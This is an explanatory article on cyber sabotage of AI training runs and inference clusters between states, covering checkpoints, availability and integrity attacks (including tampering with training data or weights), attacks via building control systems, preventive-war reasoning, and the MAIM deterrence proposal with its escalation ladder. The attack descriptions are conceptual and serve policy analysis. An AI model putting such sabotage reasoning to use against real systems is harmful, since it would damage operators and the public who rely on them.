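# Cyber disruption of AI training runs and inference clusters in conflict between states

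## Training runs, inference clusters and the ways they can be disrupted

Cyber disruption of AI computing means one state's use of hacking to stop, corrupt or damage the computers on which another state's companies and agencies train and run artificial intelligence. The targets are large data centres, most of which belong to private companies. Writers usually assume the motive would be fear of a rival's lead, since a government that expects AI to decide military or economic power may try to slow the leader down. They disagree about how states should respond to this risk. Some want states to threaten sabotage openly to deter bids for dominance, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others would protect the data centres and reassure rivals, or agree on limits long before anyone is tempted to attack. Each of these positions depends on how AI computing works, where it is located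 and how it fails.

### How a training run works

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The weights start out close to random, and a training run adjusts them over weeks or months of computing until the model is useful. The run takes place on a cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips connected by fast cables so that they work effectively as one machine.

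The run advances in steps. At each step the cluster takes a batch of data, usually text, and splits it among the chips. The chips have the current model predict the next piece of each text, compare the prediction with what the text really contains, and calculate how the error would change if each weight moved a little. This last quantity is the gradient. The chips then pool their gradients, and every copy of the model makes the same small adjustment:

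new weights = old weights − (step size × average gradient)

A large training run goes through hundreds of thousands of steps. No chip can start the next step until the results from all the chips have been averaged, so one failed chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Because every chip uses the same average, a wrong number from one chip reaches every copy of the model.

Hardware fails constantly in machines of this size, so the cluster saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume the run. After a crash, the operators replace the faulty part, load the latest checkpoint and carry on. If the cluster saves every hour, a crash loses at most an hour of computing (half an hour on average), plus the time the repair takes. A saboteur who only crashes the run does no more damage than this, as long as the checkpoints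 survive.

After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a broken program. A grader, which is often software, scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers run many copies of the model at once to produce enough attempts. The copies don't need to exchange results constantly, so this stage is easier to spread over several buildings than the first.

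### Inference, and why states now care about it

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. The operator loads the weights onto a group of chips much smaller than a training cluster and runs many such copies at once, often in several data centres. When one copy fails, its users move to another, so a service usually slows down before it stops, whereas a training run tends to stop all at once. But service lost during an outage cannot be recovered from a checkpoint, as training progress can.

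*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of how states compete over AI, compares training to designing and prototyping a new aircraft, and inference to flying it daily. It describes training as a long process that uses a lot of power steadily, typically in dedicated facilities. Inference rises and falls with demand and runs on a mixture of hardware. The study puts a server rack's power draw at 100 kilowatts or more for training and 15 to 30 kilowatts for inference. The difference is shrinking because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more computing per request than chatbots.

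Governments can no longer treat a rival's inference as just a consumer business, because running models now write software, do research and work for governments. Some of that research goes into the next generation of models, so switching off inference may also slow training. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring national power in AI first by the computing a state has for running models, and then by the number of frontier models (the most capable of their time) it can field, in the latest generation, in the last three and overall. They describe these measures as notional and their model as preliminary, but a frontier model that nobody can run has little value. Broadly, an attack on inference immediately reduces what a rival can do, while an attack on training has that effect some months later.

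### How large and how concentrated the clusters are

Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of those two sites could easily be wrong. Larger sites are coming, including a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

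Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Computing has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the largest facilities cost tens of billions of dollars, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) cited an Epoch AI figure of $35 billion for New Carlisle in May 2026.

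The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so an attacker would face dozens of important sites rather than thousands. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it sets a lower size threshold for facilities elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' October 2026 analysis *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centres are hard to protect because they are big and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take a great deal of money and labour to build.

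The same data centre may be used to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers, as Epoch AI notes in its definition of the term, and its owner may divide it among many users. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Satellite images show cooling towers and generators, but not what the chips are calculating. A state that disabled one of the world's largest sites might therefore interrupt a great deal of routine business without affecting the training run it was worried about.

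### The gap between the United States and China

Individual sites differ widely in computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 18% of the power capacity of Colossus 2 but an estimated 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The world's largest site had about that much in August 2024.

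The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026 vary. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding,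 the building of what users see on a web page. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstates that result. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things. The best Chinese models have caught up on some popular tasks but remain behind on difficult ones such as hacking. The gap had been shrinking even on those harder tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted the UK AI Security Institute's finding that two leading Chinese models performed like frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models, whose developers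 publish the weights for anyone to run, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is only an indirect measure of the gap between China and the United States. The trend may since have reversed. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

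The leader's lead over its nearest rival seems to be between four and nine months, judging by the models that companies have released. The gap between unreleased models is harder to know. A state considering sabotage would have to cause a delay that is large relative to the gap. If the leader is seven months ahead, delaying it by two weeks changes almost nothing.

### Theft and sabotage

When an attacker disrupts a training run or inference cluster, the owner loses time, quality or equipment, and the attacker gains only a better relative position. Someone who steals a model gains a copy of its weights, or of the data and methods behind them, while the owner keeps the originals.

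The motives for theft and sabotage can conflict. A state that wants to catch up has good reason to steal from a rival's laboratory and, if it succeeds, to leave the laboratory in working order, because sabotage would probably expose the access its spies depend on. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that has given up on catching up or wants nobody to build the system. The defender may be unable to tell theft from sabotage at first, because an intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter or delete them.

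Hijacking is different again because the hackers need the machines to keep working. In September 2026, Google reported that hackers with links to China were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, at the victims' expense (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*).

### Three kinds of disruption

An **availability attack** stops a system from working. The attacker might lock out the operators or cut the connections between chips. If a training run loses its cluster for three days, it is set back by those three days plus the computing done since its last checkpoint. The setback is far greater if the attacker also destroys the checkpoints. An inference service loses the capacity that its other sites cannot replace. The victim notices quickly, but may take longer to work out that the cause was an attack and not a fault.

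An **integrity attack** leaves the system running but makes its results wrong. An attacker might tamper with the training data, the software that calculates the updates or the finished weights, which could make the model weaker or unreliable at one kind of task. Meanwhile, the victim keeps paying for the run. Checkpoints help much less here because every one saved after the tampering contains the fault, and the owner has to work out which was the last good one. During inference, people may act on wrong answers before anyone notices.

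The remaining route is **physical damage through building control systems**, the computers that run a data centre's power, cooling, fire protection and doors. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they cannot run for long without cooling. Equipment normally has protective cut-offs, so an attack may cause only an outage. If it destroys hardware, recovery has to wait for replacement parts, even when the training run has a good checkpoint.

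### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence by denial means dissuading a state from an action by making it likely to fail. If a company keeps protected checkpoints and spare capacity, so that an attack delays it by a day instead of the months the attacker hoped for, a saboteur has little reason to try.

Deterrence by punishment means dissuading a state from an action by threatening it with harmful consequences, even if the action succeeds. A government that promises sanctions or retaliation for any attack on its data centres relies on this approach and has to be able to identify the attacker.

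### What the public record shows

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using cyber means to sabotage a frontier training run. States have sabotaged other kinds of computing, and in 2026 both Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres physically, with drones.

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for bombing. An availability attack can pass for an ordinary breakdown, and a good integrity attack would leave the owner with a disappointing model and no obvious culprit. Companies have commercial reasons to keep failed runs secret, and intelligence agencies rarely announce what they have found. Somebody may have tried, but any attempt did not visibly end the United States' lead, since the size of the largest site kept doubling and Chinese models were still months behind.

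## Why a state falling behind in AI might attack its rival's computing

Sabotage becomes tempting when a government believes that its rival in AI will soon be too far ahead to catch, and will then be free to do as it likes. A state that is merely behind has little reason to do this, because it can buy the leader's products, copy its methods or wait for them to get cheaper. Writers usually connect the fear of falling too far behind with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or with superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all mental work. They have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

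A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to strike. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AGI race to conflict. He counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as preventive attacks, along with missile strikes and assassinations.

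### Why a promise would not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee its outcome should be able to agree on a similar division without fighting. They may still fail because the state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the agreement once it no longer needs to, which is known as the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell (2006) as the canonical example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict. In Powell's case both sides have complete information, so bargaining can fail without either side miscalculating.

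Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50 a year from then on and its rival 40, because the war destroys the other 10. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would be better for both. But from next year the rival will be so strong that the declining state would accept 10 a year to avoid a war, and the rival will have no reason to give it more. Even if the rival hands over the whole 100 this year as compensation, the declining state gets only 140 over five years of peace, compared with 250 if it fights now.

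Patell and Guest explain why AI makes such promises especially hard to believe. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today could look trivial after AI had multiplied its wealth and power, which they call the power shift problem. American intentions could also change, because a new president may want different things and because people may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Because of this second problem, called the type shift problem, even a sincere promise might not reassure Beijing.

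RAND researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to AGI in some detail. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their framework has four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the various preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

The researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This offers only a little support, because people are bolder in exercises than in office.

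*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, as does RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Some of the reasons, according to RAND's summary of a related article, are that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and that nuclear weapons discourage aggression. But these reasons apply mainly to war. A state can hack a data centre without starting a war, so sabotage could be much more likely than war.

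### Why the fear is about sovereignty

States often lose economic ground to each other and rarely fight over it. A state that loses a market can still use its taxes, army and power to make laws to recover, but it loses those too if it loses its sovereignty. Patell and Guest call this worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They suggest that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid it. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds a historical reason for Chinese distrust: the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

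The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks an AI lead would not really threaten the sovereignty of a state with nuclear weapons. The leading state would have to destroy the other side's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no realistic way to test them beforehand. The other side could get round a missile shield, for example by smuggling weapons in. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but which the United States, despite its superiority, has been unable to stop from developing nuclear weapons.

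Fearon's argument gives China and Russia a good reason not to panic, but they may still panic. Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government may also doubt that its deterrent will survive technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Sovereignty also has a narrower meaning in this debate. Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. They propose two ratios to measure it. The first divides the computing that a state controls by all the computing available to it, and the second does the same for each generation of frontier models. A state that rents three quarters of its computing from abroad would score 0.25 on the first ratio and could lose the rented share if its supplier cut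 it off.

A June 2026 model is a diagram of causes and effects, without numbers. Chips, electricity and water limit how much computing a state's data centres can do, and new frontier models also require skilled workers and data. When one of these inputs runs short, the state invests in more of it, but the new supply takes time to arrive. These delays differ between inputs, so a state with plenty of chips may stall for lack of electricity. A rival can attack any of these inputs by means such as hacking, economic pressure and drones. If each state measures itself against the other, growth in one gives the other a reason both to build more and to sabotage its rival.

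An attacker should therefore target the scarcest input, since cutting a plentiful one changes little. So electricity or cooling could be a target even for a state mainly worried about its rival's AI model. But Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power, so their model is not evidence that this will happen.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

The figures in this example are also invented. A state puts the chance that its rival will subjugate it at 30%, and values that loss at 100. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 30. It thinks an attack would cut the chance to 20%, which would reduce the expected loss to 20. The benefit of attacking is the difference:

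(0.30 − 0.20) × 100 = 10

The state therefore gains by attacking only if its expected loss from retaliation, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is below 10. If the state sees a 25% chance that the victim will identify it and retaliate, it breaks even at a loss of 40.

The 30% combines three beliefs, and Patell and Guest note that a state may be uncertain about each. Suppose the state sees a 75% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that its rival will gain one if so, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it for subjugation. Multiplied together, these give 30%. An attack on computing affects only the second probability, and would have to cut it from 80% to about 53% to bring the total down to 20%. That would be hard to achieve by hacking. Convincing the state that its rival is less aggressive than it thought would lower the third probability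 instead. If that fell from 50% to 33%, the total would be about 20% without any attack.

The result also depends heavily on the value of the loss. A ruler who rates the end of the regime at 1,000 would accept expected retaliation of up to 100 for the same ten-point reduction. An attack could also make the rival more hostile, which might raise the chance of subjugation. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. A state that isn't sure how dangerous AI will become can wait and learn more if it expects to be able to attack later. The pressure to act now is much greater if its rival is about to move training into better-protected facilities.

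### Why hacking would probably come first

Cyber operations are attractive because they are cheap. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI require very little investment, and that a low chance of success does not deter an attacker who spends almost nothing. In the example above, a hacking attempt with a total expected loss of 1, including from retaliation, is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of subjugation by more than one percentage point.

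Cyberattacks are also deniable. The victim of a missile strike knows at once that it has been attacked, and can usually work out who did it. After a hack, the victim's government may never be sure enough of the culprit to retaliate, so the attacker has less reason to fear retaliation.

Some of the damage from a cyberattack can be reversed, unlike the damage from an explosion. Hackers who have locked an operator out of its systems can stop and restore access if the other side offers to talk. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

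States already hack one another. Delaney regards cyberattacks as normal in international affairs, while physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside the usual rules. A government could order a cyber operation without rethinking its whole foreign policy. But it might misjudge the response. AI computing is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended.

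In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. A state that was sure it faced subjugation might try hacking first, then turn to more destructive methods if hacking failed.

### Reasons to leave the rival's computers alone

China may prefer to keep stealing from American laboratories, and sabotage would make that harder. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology themselves.

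A state that is behind may also expect to catch up anyway. Chinese models are some four to nine months behind American ones, so the Chinese government could reasonably hope to match each American advance before it became decisive. Delaney thinks a large gap may never open if progress is fairly slow, or if the follower can keep stealing model weights. But a state with far fewer chips may be unable to compete even with an identical model.

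Both countries also rely on the same chip supply. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a crisis there could cut off both countries. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and would probably stop if it caught China sabotaging American clusters. Export controls slow China down, but the fewer American chips it receives, the less it has to lose by attacking.

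These motives for restraint depend on China still having a chance to catch up. If its leaders decided that they could neither steal nor build AI fast enough to do so, these motives would all weaken at about the same time.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole sequence in a review of the debate over MAIM, the proposal that states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. He breaks the prediction into three premises:

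| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

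Delaney can multiply these probabilities, however closely the events are connected, if each figure really takes the earlier premises into account. The second probability is conditional on the first premise being true, and the third is conditional on the first two. The premises therefore don't need to be "largely independent", as Delaney claims in justifying the multiplication, and in fact they aren't.

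The third may not. As Delaney himself says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. So if China does attack, it has probably seen signs that Washington would back down, and unless it has misread them, the chance of that should be higher than it looked beforehand. An estimate of 60% that didn't allow for this might need to be 75%, which would raise the product to about 32%.

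A bigger problem is that Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, and the first two premises together come to 42%. The third only adds that the United States gives in. On his figures, the chance that China tries anything at all must be higher than 42%, because an attack that caused a shorter delay would not satisfy the second premise. The 25% also leaves out the possibility that the United States holds back because it foresees an attack, which would make the attack unnecessary.

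Delaney's figures therefore imply at least a 42% probability that China would attempt sabotage. That seems high for a government that may not believe in superintelligence.

### The United States, Russia and the middle powers

The leader can have a motive to attack too. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes sense, since a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and would be fighting an opponent without it, while a follower would have to guess what AGI could do. On this view, Chinese data centres may be as much at risk as American ones, at least after a breakthrough.

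The United States has no such monopoly at present. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues, who report the remark, take his government's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that it has not consistently treated AI as a race. The United States also has less drastic ways to slow China, and would probably tighten those controls again before it resorted to sabotage.

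Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. It also risks less by attacking, because it has little chance of catching up anyway. But a nuclear state that fears a rival's AI lead can strengthen its deterrent instead of attacking the rival's computers. Russia has responded to a similar fear in this way before. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's work on new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a long-range nuclear torpedo.

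Middle powers vary most. Clancy and Naugle expect some to give up on building their own AI and use an ally's. These states would lose service if someone sabotaged the ally's clusters, so they have a stake in protecting them. They may still worry about depending on a foreign government, but sabotage would not make them less dependent.

A middle power hostile to the United States might attack data centres even if it does not fear superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran's list of potential targets included Microsoft and Nvidia alongside Boeing, which suggests that Iran saw the data centres as part of American power in the region.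 Mueller similarly argues that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces.

### What China appears to believe

The case for expecting a Chinese preventive attack depends on Chinese leaders believing that an AI lead could be decisive, and the public evidence that they believe this is thin. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Their evidence is indirect because it comes from journalists and outside analysts rather than from statements by Chinese leaders.

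Delaney adds that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. This makes an attack less likely for now. But if China's government changed its mind late, it could attack more abruptly, because it would have less time for theft, negotiation or catching up.

Chinese military researchers seem to see American companies as a source of state power. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that these researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with the power of the United States. If Chinese planners still think this way, private ownership will not protect a cluster, and a promise by the American government alone may not reassure them.

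There are some signs that China's attitude is changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A year later, they still did not think a visible race had begun, but they warned that China might feel compelled to join one if American talk of a race took hold. The apparent widening of the gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 also gives Beijing more reason to worry. Its public silence is only modestly reassuring, since a government considering covert sabotage would be unlikely to reveal its reasons.

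## The case for threatening sabotage to restrain rivals

If fear of a rival's AI is likely to tempt governments into sabotage anyway, they could try to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

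The authors prefer MAIM to three other strategies: leaving AI alone, agreeing on a moratorium, and racing for a monopoly. They think a moratorium would be unstable because either side could break it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper, Hendrycks (2025) also argues against an American "AI Manhattan Project" to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). He expects rivals would easily find its data centres and sabotage them.

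### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will disrupt a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, because their survival would be at stake. A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could use it against them, and one that lost control would endanger everybody. The paper describes this situation as already close to the default.

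In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend making the threat of sabotage orderly. They want states to replace the default, which they call "unstructured preemption", with known rules, limits on the damage and, eventually, inspections. They explicitly deny advocating attacks. The paper's summary has also become more careful, changing from states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects in the launch post to states "may threaten to sabotage" them in the later text.

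One reader of the launch post complained that the paper presented things its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. This matters because the paper's recommendation depends on its prediction that states would sabotage each other. If they would do so anyway, an open threat at least makes their behaviour easier to foresee, but if they wouldn't, the threat creates a new danger.

As evidence for the prediction, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. But preparing an attack is much less risky than carrying one out, and there is little public sign that China's leaders believe an AI lead could be decisive. In a March 2025 interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier,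 Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and did not claim that China was already discussing such sabotage.

### Why the red line is intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI" would be too vague to influence a rival. They propose drawing the red line at intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers.

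The authors fear recursion partly because of its speed. In the interview, Hendrycks compares OpenAI's roughly 200 researchers with 100,000 AIs doing research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The AIs would do the work of ten million people, 50,000 times what the original staff could do. Progress would speed up by much less, because experiments also need chips, and the AIs would be using many of them.

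Even a far smaller acceleration could change the balance of power, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja answer an objection from two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. The critics doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and recursion lets it do ten years of research in one year, while the follower continues at the old pace. At the end of that year the lead, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is:

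7 + 120 − 12 = 115

That is more than nine years. The follower would do better if it could steal the results or start a recursion of its own.

The other fear is loss of control. People would have little chance to check what the AI systems were building, so Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the allies of a state that began a recursion would be alarmed. A government that trusts the United States not to abuse its power could still object for this reason.

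The red line would also permit most AI work. Companies could still train and sell models as long as people direct the research, and Hendrycks expects states to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

In practice, however, a laboratory is likely to hand research over to AI a task at a time, so the recursion would have no obvious starting day. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival hardly any time to escalate step by step. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that if the recursion were faster, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines.

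### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with espionage, which a government needs to find out what its rival is building and whether it has crossed the red line. Spying does no direct damage, but if the target catches the spies, it learns that someone is paying attention. States have already reached this stage. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their concern was theft, so their testimony is not evidence that China is preparing sabotage.

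The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Covert sabotage can delay a project without a public confrontation, but it is a poor way to send a message, because a developer who blames the failure on a bug doesn't know that anyone has objected.

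An overt cyberattack solves that problem. If the attacker visibly disrupts a data centre, for example by interfering with its power or cooling, the target can see that a rival objects strongly enough to act openly. The attacker also shows that it could do more, while leaving both sides room to negotiate.

If that fails, a state may attack the data centre physically, showing that it is willing to risk war to stop the project. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres, but Iran was fighting a regional war, not enforcing a limit on AI.

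The last step in escalation is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. A state would go this far only to show its rival that it considered its own survival at stake.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use these steps to express growing discomfort and show they are willing to go further. If a rival keeps fortifying its data centres and refuses to negotiate, they say, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This is doubtful, because a company with no plans for dominance would also strengthen its defences after someone hacked it, and its government might refuse to negotiate under attack. A state that took this as proof of aggression could escalate in response to reactions that its own sabotage had provoked.

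### Why the authors want more cyber options

A government with only spies and missiles has to choose between watching a dangerous project and bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop cyberattacks as a third option. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States should prepare cyberattacks on foreign data centres and the power plants around them to avoid the need for missile strikes, which he called "pretty needless". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* in March 2025, Hendrycks and Schmidt similarly urged the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival AI programmes.

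Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If so, taking away a state's ability to hack could make it more dangerous.

This argument assumes that cyberattacks can delay a project long enough to matter. A commenter on the launch post doubted that they could reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, especially across dozens of major data centre campuses. If the commenter is right, the cyberattacks in the middle of the escalation ladder would do little to restrain a rival, and a frightened government would soon be considering missiles again.

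A cyber threat is also hard to make credible. A state can test a missile in public and still have others like it, but if it shows how it would get into a rival's data centre, the rival can close that route. The attacker may therefore have to make its threat without proving that it can carry it out.

### How to keep the standoff stable

The first supporting measure is to make the escalation ladder known in advance. If each government knows which acts would provoke which responses, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. A plan to sabotage a rival can't deter that rival if it is kept secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which means that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows.

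They also recommend building large data centres away from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, which means aiming at military bases rather than populations. Distance from a city would help most in a physical attack. A cyberattack that disabled a power plant shared with a city would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, however remote the data centre was. Giving the largest sites their own supply would be a substantial undertaking, since each uses as much power as a big city.

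One measure is an understanding not to race to fortify data centres. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country with a good missile shield might be tempted to strike first, expecting to stop whatever missiles the other side had left. Staying vulnerable made a first strike less attractive to both sides. Similarly, fortifying an AI project to put it out of rivals' reach would give them a reason to attack before the work was complete.

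Hendrycks recommends that companies have security good enough to stop terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but he regards security against superpowers as daunting and much less important. He told Frazier and colleagues that such security would take many years and make American companies less competitive, for example if they had to dismiss their Chinese researchers or put everyone through security clearance. This approach is difficult because defences against criminals also obstruct states. The ABM Treaty limited radars and missile launchers, which are large and few. A treaty limiting how well companies could fix their software would be much harder to write.

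Inspection would help states avoid attacking the wrong target, since a recursion can look like ordinary computing from outside. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let states make observation flights over each other's territory. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that an AI inspector could examine a developer's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, so the developer would not have to reveal its secrets. States could also verify where chips are. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand such access, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would hurry to accept inspections without such pressure.

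Joint off-switches would go further by letting several governments halt a project through an agreed mechanism, without hacking it. This would be less dangerous than sabotage if everyone trusted the switch, but governments that trusted each other enough to install one might not need MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might eventually accept a recursion if it were multilateral or its benefits were clearly shared, though he expected this to come much later.

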